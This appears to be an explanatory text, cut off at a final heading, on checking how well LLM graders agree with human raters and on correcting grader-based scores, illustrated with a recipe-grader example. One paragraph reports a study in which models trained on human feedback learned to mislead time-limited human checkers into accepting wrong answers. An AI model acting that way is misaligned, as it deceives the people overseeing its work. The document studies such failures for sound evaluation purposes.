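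Sensitivity and specificity measure each kind of error separately. They don't change just because the share of flawed recipes changes, but they do depend on which flaws the sample contains. A grader with a specificity of 90% could catch every missing step and miss all the stray peanut butter, if only a tenth of the flawed recipes contain peanut butter.

Correlation is a common measure when the grader gives scores instead of verdicts. It measures whether the grader's scores rise and fall with the human ones, so a grader that marks every output two points too high can still have a perfect correlation. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical grader that marks 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa, which measures agreement, is only 0.45.

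Correlations between human and grader averages for each model can also be based on very little data. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared these averages for five models. The grader's coherence score had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings of how well an answer preserved nuance, which wasn't statistically significant with so few models.

Average over-marking is the grader's mean score minus the human mean. It measures leniency, which correlation doesn't measure, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as DeepSeek-V3's partly did when it marked university-level proofs. Over-marking can also differ between the models that the grader scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a grader scored GPT models' outputs 0.33 points above the human average and Claude models' outputs 0.15 points above. Marking every model up by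 the same amount wouldn't change their ranking, but a gap like this favours the GPT models. The 0.18-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

### Close agreement with different scores

Thakur and colleagues tested graders on trivia answers, an easy task on which people hardly ever disagree. Three people marked 1,200 answers and agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Most of the graders, now obsolete, also had high percentage agreement with people. The study also used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but calculates it from the two raters' combined pass rate. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi was only 0.59.

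Graders that agreed with humans more than 90% of the time could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one. The agreement figure is presumably an average over the nine models that answered the questions, with much lower agreement on some of them, because a grader that disagrees on fewer than 10% of a model's answers can't move that model's score by more than 10 points. A developer who reports one figure for all models would miss these differences. Even graders with a Scott's pi above 0.80 gave scores up to 5 points from the human ones, enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

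Graders that agreed poorly with humans on single answers sometimes still ranked models well. Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, because its errors were similar from one model to the next. Gemma 2B was less consistent, marking some models too high and others far too low. A grader like Mistral could help a developer choose between models but would be unreliable for filtering individual answers.

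Han and colleagues tested 54 models as graders on 1,994 answers from systems that look up documents before replying. The models and three people compared each answer with a reference and marked it wrong, partly right or right. Agreement between two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.801.

In the first stage, 36 graders had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second stage used kappa to measure how often each grader gave exactly the same marks as the three people, after allowing for chance. A grader passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with each other. Only 27 of the 36 passed, so a high correlation with human scores did not guarantee close agreement on exact marks.

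The second cut-off is rather arbitrary. The standard deviation comes from three values, one for each pair of people, and the number of graders that pass ranges from 18 to 33 depending on how many standard deviations the test allows. Han and colleagues call four graders "super-consistent" for scoring above the human range, but these graders had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above 0.801. The human baseline is also specific to this task, which has reference answers and three possible marks. A developer whose cooks reach a kappa of 0.5 on practicality shouldn't expect a grader to reach 0.8.

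### Clinicians in Rwanda

Agreement is much lower when raters judge an answer's general qualities. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) used 524 questions of the kind that community health workers in Rwanda ask. Five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including logical reasoning, omission of important information and understanding of the local context. Two of them rated each answer separately, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

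Five LLM graders rated the same answers using the same rubric and four examples of human scores. The team counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Grader | Criteria on which it matched the clinicians | Usual error on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 of 11 | Mixed |
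| MedGemma | 3 of 11 | Mixed |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 | Too harsh |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 | Too lenient |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 | Mixed |

Averaged across all criteria, Claude was neither clearly stricter nor clearly more lenient than the clinicians. But it was too strict on some criteria and too lenient on others, and these errors balanced out, so the average made it look more accurate than it was.

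Even the four matches are limited evidence, because the test compares average scores, and a grader can have the same average as the clinicians while preferring different answers. Agreement on individual answers was low, with an average kappa of 0.22 between a grader and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two graders. (As in the Olympiad study, this kappa penalises large disagreements more.) A developer who took agreement between graders as a sign of accuracy would therefore have overestimated how well they reproduced the clinicians' judgement.

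All the graders failed on demographic bias. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw problems in some. If most answers deserve a perfect score, a grader that always gives one will have high percentage agreement with the clinicians but a kappa of zero.

Williams and colleagues also combined the graders into juries. A jury that gave every grader equal weight matched the clinicians on one criterion. A second jury, whose weights were chosen to bring its scores close to the clinicians', matched them on five. The team chose those weights using the same ratings it tested the jury on, so the jury might do worse on new answers.

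Some graders agreed less with clinicians after a switch from English to Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The average distance from the clinicians' scores grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma and 0.12 for GPT-5, but shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. A developer who plans to use a grader in several languages needs human ratings in each of them.

Other medical studies, such as the test of GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, have found much better agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with the physicians' verdict on 93.1% of the answers (kappa 0.852). Both tests used explicit criteria, and HealthBench's were specific to each question. Williams and colleagues suggest that their own general criteria and five-point scale may explain part of the difference. They also used one simple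 prompt without trying to improve it, so their results are a baseline that better prompts might improve on.

### When experts disagree with each other

A grader can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports written by an automated system. To check the grader, the study asked 50 people with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI to each choose the better report from one of ten pairs, with five people judging each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 matched the majority choice on eight of the ten pairs.

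A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without knowing more than they do, if its choices vary less than theirs. Suppose that each expert independently picks the majority's favourite of two reports 70% of the time. Two experts agree when they both pick the favourite or both pick the other report, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A grader that always picked the favourite would agree with any one expert 70% of the time.

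This makes the agreement between two individual experts an easy standard to meet. A more demanding test compares how often the grader matches the majority with how often a single expert does when left out of the vote. Ten pairs are too few for either comparison to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% is 54% to 80%, so the grader may not really agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

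The experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A grader that matches their choices well has learned something about their preferences, but those preferences may have little to do with which report contains better research.

### Whether a score always means the same thing

The grader agrees with the cooks when they reach the same verdict on a recipe. It is well calibrated if a given score, or stated level of confidence, corresponds to the same quality each time. For example, when a well-calibrated grader gives recipes an 80% chance of being sound, about 80% of them are.

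To check this, the developer groups the recipes by the grader's stated confidence and counts how many in each group the cooks consider sound. The numbers below are invented.

| Stated chance that the recipe is sound | Recipes | Sound according to the cooks | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70 | 64 | 91% |
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated chance and the actual share, weighted by the size of each group:

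$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert s_b - p_b \rvert$$

In group $b$, $n_b$ is the number of recipes, $s_b$ is the share that are sound and $p_b$ is the stated chance. $N$ is the total number of recipes. Here the error is about 9 percentage points. The grader is too confident about the first group and not confident enough about the others.

The table also shows why a developer can't rely on this grader's confidence to find flawed recipes. Six of the ten flawed recipes are in the group with the highest confidence. If the developer asked a cook to check only the ten recipes with the lowest confidence, the cook would find two of the flawed ones.

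Good calibration doesn't by itself make a grader useful. If 90% of recipes are sound, a grader that gives every recipe a 90% chance of being sound is perfectly calibrated but can't tell good recipes from bad ones. A grader can also rank recipes correctly but score them too high. If it gives a 9 to recipes that cooks would score 6, a pass mark of 7 lets mediocre recipes through. Raising the pass mark fixes this if the grader overscores every recipe by the same amount.

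It often isn't the same everywhere. A grader might be generous with desserts and strict with soups, or generous with one model's writing. Researchers who study exams have long had to separate the quality of a piece of work from the strictness of the person marking it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies one of their methods, the many-facet Rasch model, to eight people and 17 language models scoring 1,600 news summaries. In its usual form, the model is:

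$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \alpha - \delta - \tau_k$$

$P_k$ is the probability that a rater gives score $k$. It depends on the quality of the summary ($\theta$), the strictness of the rater ($\alpha$), the difficulty of the criterion ($\delta$) and how hard it is to move up from score $k-1$ to score $k$ ($\tau_k$). The method can correct for a rater who is consistently strict. A developer can use the ratings that still don't fit to find and read summaries that a rater judged unusually.

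### Evidence from food and recipes

Few studies compare a grader's judgements about food with people's, and none of those below tests a recipe grader like the one in the running example. Vij and colleagues came closest to building such a grader. They replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter grader with a 7-billion-parameter one to get more accurate scores, but without ratings from cooks it is hard to know whether accuracy improved.

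The most relevant comparison with human judgement concerns diet advice. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 questions about topics such as managing disease through diet and avoiding allergens. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each question, and ten registered dietitians chose the better answer. GPT-4 served as the grader.

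| Comparison | Agreement on the better answer |
|---|---|
| Grader and dietitians | 64% |
| Grader told to act as a dietitian, and dietitians | 68% |
| Dietitians with each other | 75% |
| Grader and people without training in the field | 80% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the grader was closer to chance than to perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 64% to 68% when the grader was instructed to act as a dietitian, but that is a difference of one question out of 25. The results for separate criteria are even less certain, because each figure appears to come from about ten questions. Agreement on accuracy was 56% without the instruction and 67% with it, while agreement on professional standards was 80% in both cases.

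The explanations are more informative. The dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and diabetes, and one preferred an answer because it said "milk" where the other answer said "dairy". GPT-4 often repeated details from the answers without identifying advice that was wrong or harmful. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while dietitians wanted short explanations that a client could follow.

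A developer who recruited ordinary internet users to test this grader would have reported 80% agreement, making the grader look better than the dietitians' verdicts suggest. Szymanski and colleagues think the grader may agree more with untrained people because developers train chat models mainly on the preferences of non-experts. Ordinary users can judge whether the steps in the noodle recipe are clear, but the developer needs someone with food safety training to judge whether the chicken would be safe to eat.

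In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) studied how much of a generated recipe already existed online. For each of 20 recipes generated by the model Mixtral, annotators looked for every ingredient and step in 18 web pages. Language models then attempted the same matching.

On ingredients, two annotators chose the same option 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The best combination of models, in which Llama 3.1 8B extracted the ingredient lists and Gemma 2 9B did the matching, reached 77.8%. The real gap is probably wider, because the team counted the model as right if it matched either person on pages with two annotators, and the model chose from three options instead of four.

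Cooking steps were harder than ingredients for both the annotators and the models. The annotators agreed 74.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63, while the models reached only 35% to 50% with four options. The models reached about 75% with two options and a better prompt for extracting the steps, but that is an easier task, so the result isn't comparable with the human figure. This fits the general pattern that graders do better when the evidence is in one place. An ingredient is usually a single item in a list, but a step involves an action, a tool and several ingredients that the text may only imply.

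None of this measures whether a recipe is good. Kvapil and Fajčík ignored quantities, so their method couldn't detect the extra salt in the noodle dish. They planned to have models check for nonsense, such as yeast in a pasta recipe, but hadn't yet built or tested that part.

Another test uses home cooks' opinions as the standard. In AIMS's *Sustainable Food Recipe Preference Prediction*, six language models predict which of two Food.com recipes has the higher average user rating, across 500 pairs. Success would show that a model can predict popularity, which is useful for a recipe site, but not that it can catch dangerous instructions. Cooks may correct an obvious mistake as they go, and those who enjoy a dish will rate it highly even if the instructions would have led a beginner to undercook the chicken.

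### Recipes for materials

*Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AlchemyBench benchmark. Eight materials scientists scored 20 model-written "recipes", taking 23 minutes over each on average, and four language models scored the same ones. These recipes are laboratory procedures for making substances such as battery electrodes, and evidence about grading them doesn't carry over to food recipes. However, the study shows how much a result can depend on the choice of experts.

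The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of all eight experts and 0.80 with three experts from one institution, who were the most confident in their ratings. The November version instead agreed more with all eight (0.75) than with the three (0.63). The best grader therefore depended on which experts it was compared with. With only 20 procedures, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.8, so these differences may be due to chance.

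The experts themselves disagreed about whether a laboratory could carry out the procedures. Kim and colleagues measured their consistency with the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency and values near or below zero mean none. For feasibility, the correlation was 0.70 among the three confident experts but −0.58 among all eight. The three could be confident and still wrong, and as colleagues from one institution, they may agree because they use the same equipment and methods. If so, a grader that matches them reflects one laboratory's view of what is feasible.

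### When human ratings are a poor standard

Every statistic above treats the human verdict as correct, but a fluent answer can fool people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of rewarding answers that people prefer. People with limited time checked the models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. They accepted more of the wrong answers from models after this training than before it, although the models had not become better at the tasks. If a developer tested graders against such ratings, a grader that accepted the same mistakes would look accurate, and one that caught them would look too strict.

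Expert raters also have preferences that may be unrelated to quality. The Rwandan clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher score to an answer written by another clinician than to one written by a model. Some of the clinician-written answers may have been better suited to local practice, and the study can't separate that from preference. The clinicians also slightly favoured longer answers.

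A rating scale may not capture what experts notice. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), teachers compared learning activities from several AI systems. Neither the teachers' scores nor the grader's clearly separated the systems, and the grader's were close to the maximum on several criteria. The teachers' written comments distinguished the systems better. Agreement between the two sets of scores would have been poor evidence that the grader could judge teaching, because the rubric left out much of what the teachers cared about.

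Sometimes more than one rating is reasonable. One cook may give a mild noodle dish a 4 for flavour because it suits children, while another gives it a 2 because the user asked for a peanut-style sauce and expected more spice. Recording only the average, 3, produces a score that neither cook would defend. A close majority vote has a similar problem.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways to handle disagreement between raters. A developer can collect many independent ratings and keep all of them, which is expensive and still doesn't determine who is right. Or the raters can discuss the answer and reach a consensus, as the Rwandan clinicians did and as committees do when they write medical guidelines. This gives a clearer standard but hides how much the raters disagreed at first. The team kept no record of how scores changed during discussion, so it couldn't tell whether the graders differed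 from the clinicians mainly on answers the clinicians had initially disagreed about.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, found that forcing raters to pick a single option can lead a developer to choose a worse grader, because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently. They propose having raters mark every rating they consider reasonable, so that a grader loses credit only for choosing one the raters would reject. For the mild noodle dish, the cooks might accept any score from 2 to 4, but they would probably agree that only one verdict is acceptable for chicken at 55 °C.

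When a grader disagrees with experts, the grader may be right, as Williams and colleagues point out. A developer can test for this by slipping recipes with planted errors into the sample that the cooks rate. Suppose the cooks catch only 6 of 10 planted salt errors. A perfect grader would reject all ten recipes, and the comparison would count four of those correct rejections as mistakes. The developer should then correct the cooks' verdicts on those recipes before calculating anything, and have someone check the salt in the rest of the sample by comparing the quantities with the number of servings.

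## Correcting scores for the grader's known errors

If the developer knows how often the recipe grader makes each kind of error, a short formula can turn its pass rate into an estimate of how many recipes are sound. The estimate depends on the cooks' ratings, and it can be badly wrong for recipes unlike the ones they rated.

### From the pass rate to the share of sound recipes

The recipes that a grader passes are a mixture of sound ones and flawed ones that got through. If $\theta$ is the true share of sound recipes, the pass rate $p$ is:

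$$p = \theta \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

The first term is the sound recipes that pass and the second is the flawed ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues proposed using it for graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

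Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recipe grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, and passes 80% of a model's recipes. The formula gives 0.30 / 0.45, so about 67% of the recipes are sound. Of every 100 recipes, the grader passes about 63 of the 67 sound ones and 17 of the 33 flawed ones, for a total of about 80.

Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, and the grader's specificity on the new model's recipes is only 0.30. If the grader again passes 80%, the formula gives 0.10 / 0.25, or 40%. The two models have the same raw pass rate, and a developer who reused the old specificity would also report the same corrected rate for both, 67%.

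The raw pass rate can also be too low. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50, the pass rate is too high when fewer than about 91% of the recipes are sound. Above that threshold it is too low, because the grader wrongly rejects more recipes than it wrongly accepts. The raw pass rate also understates progress. If the share of sound recipes rises from 67% to 77%, the pass rate rises by only 4.5 points.

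The same approach works for a grader that gives scores from 1 to 5, but the developer then has to estimate how often the grader changes each true score to each of the others. That means estimating 20 error rates instead of two, which requires enough rated recipes at every score. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-point scale on which the grader avoided extreme scores. It put about 312 of 1,000 items in a category that should have held 250. The correction reduced that count to about 265, though the corrected counts varied more from run to run.

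### When the denominator nears zero

The denominator, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the share of sound recipes the grader passes minus the share of flawed ones it passes. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies errors in the other numbers. When J is 0.45, a pass rate that is one point too high by chance raises the estimate by about two points.

The most lenient working grader in the earlier comparison with cooks passed 99% of sound recipes and 90% of flawed ones, so its J was about 0.09. Its pass rate would be 90% if every recipe were flawed and 99% if all were sound. Each point of chance variation in the pass rate therefore moves the estimated share of sound recipes by about 11 points. A pass rate of 85% would give a negative estimate, a sign that the error rates are badly estimated or don't apply to these recipes. If J is zero, the grader passes sound and flawed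 recipes equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality.

Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a developer whose grader has a low J should usually trust all the estimates less instead of looking for a better formula. A low J isn't unusual, since graders do little better than chance on some hard benchmarks.

### How the human sample widens the interval

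The developer doesn't know the grader's true sensitivity and specificity, only estimates from the recipes that the cooks rated. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $n$ is the number of recipes the grader scored. The cooks rated $m_1$ sound recipes and $m_0$ flawed ones. The 95% interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with small adjustments for small samples.

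Suppose the grader scores 1,000 recipes, and the cooks have rated 100 sound recipes and 100 flawed ones. In the first invented example, the corrected estimate is 67%, plus or minus 11 points. An interval based only on the 1,000 grades would run from about 78% to 82% and miss the true value. Grading more recipes barely narrows the margin, which would still be about 10 points with an unlimited number. The mix of rated recipes matters more. If the cooks had rated 180 sound recipes and 20 flawed ones, the margin would be 18 points.

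Lee and colleagues suggest first rating about ten answers of each kind, then using the rough error rates from those to decide how to divide the remaining ratings. A developer needs more flawed answers when the grader passes few answers overall or makes most of its mistakes on flawed ones. But nobody knows whether a recipe is flawed until the cooks have rated it, so finding 100 flawed ones may mean rating many more than 200.

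They also give an example in which about 200 human-labelled answers make the interval narrower than 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because the grader's pass rate is 30%, the rate expected if every answer were wrong, so the lower half of the interval is cut off at zero. With the recipe grader's numbers, an interval that narrow would require about 740 rated recipes, even with unlimited grading.

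Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini pick the winners, estimated its error rates from a tenth of the votes, and corrected the win rates it gave six models. The correction reduced the average bias for every model, and the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

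If the cooks miss some errors, the formula estimates how many recipes the cooks would pass, not how many are sound. Using more raters per recipe makes each verdict more reliable but leaves less money for rating other recipes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology of how to divide a rating budget. Rating many examples with a few raters each worked best when the standard was the majority verdict, as it is here. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per example.

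### Combining many grades with a few human ratings

Since the developer needs human ratings anyway, the cooks could rate a random sample of the new model's recipes and ignore the grader. In the invented example, 200 such ratings would estimate the share of sound recipes to within 6.5 points, compared with 11 for the corrected grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected grader does better. A grader that is equally accurate on sound and flawed answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are sound. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

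Prediction-powered inference combines the cooks' ratings with the grader's scores. The cooks rate a random sample of the new model's recipes, and the grader scores that sample and a much larger set. The developer then takes the grader's pass rate on the large set and subtracts the grader's average error on the sample, measured against the cooks' ratings. Suppose the grader passes 80% of 1,000 recipes. On a separate sample of 200, the cooks pass 66% and the grader passes 79%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 13 = 67%.

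A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the grader gets:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that the cooks pass, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the grader's pass rates on the large set and on the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple version. PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the estimate least variable, and this $\lambda$ falls towards zero as J does. If the grader is useless, the estimate therefore relies on the cooks' ratings alone, whereas the correction formula would multiply the noise.

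The table compares the margins in the invented example.

| Method | What the cooks rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 100 sound and 100 flawed recipes, which can come from other models | 11 points |
| Cooks' ratings alone | 200 random recipes from the new model | 6.5 points |
| PPI++ | 200 random recipes from the new model | 5.7 points |

Adding 1,000 grades from the grader to the cooks' ratings helps about as much as having the cooks rate another 60 recipes. This grader passes half of the flawed recipes, so the gain is modest. A better grader would save the cooks more work.

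Prediction-powered inference needs the cooks to rate a sample that resembles the recipes under test. Lee and colleagues show that its estimate becomes biased if the share of sound recipes differs between the two, for example because the cooks rated recipes from an older, better model. The correction formula still works after such a change if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the cooks' ratings can be reused for the next model.

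### Estimating the grader's effect along with the result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, proposes using a Bayesian generalised linear model to estimate the grader's effect and the result of interest together. The model predicts each score from a weighted sum of factors, such as whether a person or a language model gave the score, which model wrote the answer and how long the answer is. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains the method, and its paper *Skewed Score* sets it out in full.

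For the recipe grader, a simple version could be:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{1-P(\text{pass})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 G + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 GN$$

$G$ is 1 if the language model gave the verdict and 0 if a cook did. $N$ is 1 for the new model's recipes and 0 for the old model's. The weight $\beta_1$ measures how much more lenient the grader is than the cooks on the old model's recipes, and $\beta_2$ measures how much better the new model is according to the cooks. The last weight, $\beta_3$, measures the grader's extra leniency, if any, towards the new model's recipes.

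Suppose the cooks pass 60% of both models' recipes, while the grader passes 70% of the old model's and 80% of the new model's. Then $\beta_1$ is 0.44, $\beta_2$ is zero and $\beta_3$ is 0.54. The ten-point improvement in the grader's scores comes entirely from its extra leniency towards the new model. Without the $\beta_3$ term, the estimate of $\beta_2$ would include part of that leniency, and the new model's recipes would appear better than the old model's.

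The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single number. AISI considers this useful because evaluation data are often limited or noisy. The same approach can handle scores from 1 to 10 or counts of mistakes. It can also show where disagreement comes from, which a single kappa can't. For example, if the grader and the cooks disagree mostly about long recipes, a term for length will show this.

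But the statistical model can only estimate effects that the developer includes, and estimating $\beta_3$ still requires human ratings of the new model's recipes. With a few dozen ratings, the range for $\beta_3$ would be wide, and the developer would have to report that the improvement might not be real.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

The methods above correct an average but don't change individual verdicts. A developer who filters individual recipes could send those with uncertain verdicts to a cook. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on students' short answers to science questions. Qwen 2.5 72B graded each answer ten times, using a rubric and a reference answer. If too few of the ten runs agreed, the answer would go to a person.

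The table shows the results for the loosest and strictest thresholds.

| Grading scheme | Threshold | Answers graded by the model | Accuracy on those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | Loosest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Correct or incorrect | Strictest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five categories | Loosest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five categories | Strictest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

In the two-way scheme, referring answers to people removed some of the model's errors but left most of them. Out of every 100 answers, the model graded about 22 wrongly at the loosest threshold and 16 at the strictest. The strictest threshold sent about 13 more answers to people than the loosest, but the model had already graded about half of those correctly. With five categories, people would have had to grade nearly half of the answers, and about 19 in 100 would still have been graded wrongly.

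The strictest threshold, 95%, required all ten runs to agree. Even then, the model was wrong on almost one answer in five in the simpler scheme. Repeated runs can reveal where a grader is inconsistent, but not a mistake it makes every time. They also cost ten times as much as a single run. Deng and colleagues have not yet tried the system in a live course.

A developer who refers the recipes the grader is unsure about to cooks should therefore also send them a random sample of the confident verdicts. Otherwise, nobody will see the errors in the largest group. The grader's sensitivity and specificity also differ on the recipes it keeps, because those are easier on average. The developer should measure both on those recipes alone, correct their pass rate, and then combine it with the cooks' verdicts on the rest, weighting each group by its size.

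### When a new model changes the error rates

Reusing the cooks' ratings for a new model saves money only if the grader makes the same errors on that model's recipes. Fiedler tested whether graders make the same errors on different models' answers, using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answer key gives each model's true accuracy. Two graders marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, one grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

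The table shows the estimated difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the two models with Mistral Large as the grader. A positive number means Gemma is more accurate. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Method | Maths (true difference +0.3) | Biology (true difference +4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
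| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate ratings | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put Qwen clearly ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the apparent gap, which would have made a developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference threefold. With a grader this weak, PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled answers, so an unrepresentative set would bias its estimate.

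The maths result shows that developers can be misled even if they check the grader first. The grader's J was moderate for both models, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference could have been due to chance. Yet correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models made Qwen look clearly better when the two were practically tied.

The two papers recommend different methods because they make different assumptions. Lee and colleagues favour the correction formula because it still works when the share of sound answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates don't. They acknowledge that length or style could break this assumption. Fiedler shows that the error rates differed between two ordinary models, and prefers PPI++ with ratings of each model's answers. PPI++ is safer for comparing models unless the developer has already checked that the grader's error rates are the same for each.

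If the cause of the change is known, the developer may be able to correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. If the recipe grader is lenient towards long recipes and the new model writes more of them, correcting each group separately and then combining the results would account for the change. This correction wouldn't help with a new kind of flaw that the grader misses at any length.

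### The shelf life of a fine-tuned grader

A grader fine-tuned on answers from one generation of models can be less accurate on answers from the next. Singh, Xu and colleagues (*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ICLR 2026) trained three models as graders, using three training methods for each. In every test item, the grader saw a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, both from the same model, and had to choose the correct one.

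The team sorted the models that wrote the answers into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition maths problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The weak group represented today's models and the strong group future ones. On these problems, all nine graders trained on weak answers did worse on strong ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining the graders on strong answers improved their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training data.

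The reverse change, from training on strong answers to marking weak ones, was easier. Accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below to 2.1 points above that of graders trained on weak answers. A developer who can use only one training set should therefore usually prefer recent answers. Continuing to train an existing grader on newer answers balanced performance on old and new answers better than training on either alone.

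All the graders also did somewhat worse on questions that weren't in their training data. A recipe grader fine-tuned on dinner recipes might do worse on preserves or baby food, even if the same model writes all the recipes.

The weak and strong groups only roughly correspond to older and newer models. Ministral-8B, in the weak group, was released in October 2024, a month after Qwen2.5-7B, which is in the strong group. The results are therefore mainly about stronger answers rather than newer ones, and the accuracy of newer graders may change differently over time. A change in pairwise accuracy also can't be used directly in the correction formula, because it doesn't show whether sensitivity or specificity has changed.

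Prompted graders can fail more severely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of safety graders can fall to near chance when the kind of output they grade changes.

### What to report

Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a corrected score with an interval that covers both the graded answers and the human-labelled ones. Fiedler adds a more detailed checklist. Applied to the recipe grader, it would have the developer state:

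- whether the published figure is a raw pass rate or a corrected one, and which correction was used
- whether it describes one model or compares several
- how many recipes the cooks rated, and whether those recipes came from each model under test or from just one
- what the interval covers, such as the choice of recipes, the choice of rated recipes and variation between runs
- the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals
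- for a comparison, the difference in J between the models, also with an interval

When these numbers look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against trying several corrections and publishing the most favourable one. In the biology example, a developer with the right diagnostics could honestly have reported only that this grader's scores couldn't show which model was better.

### Re-checking a grader in use

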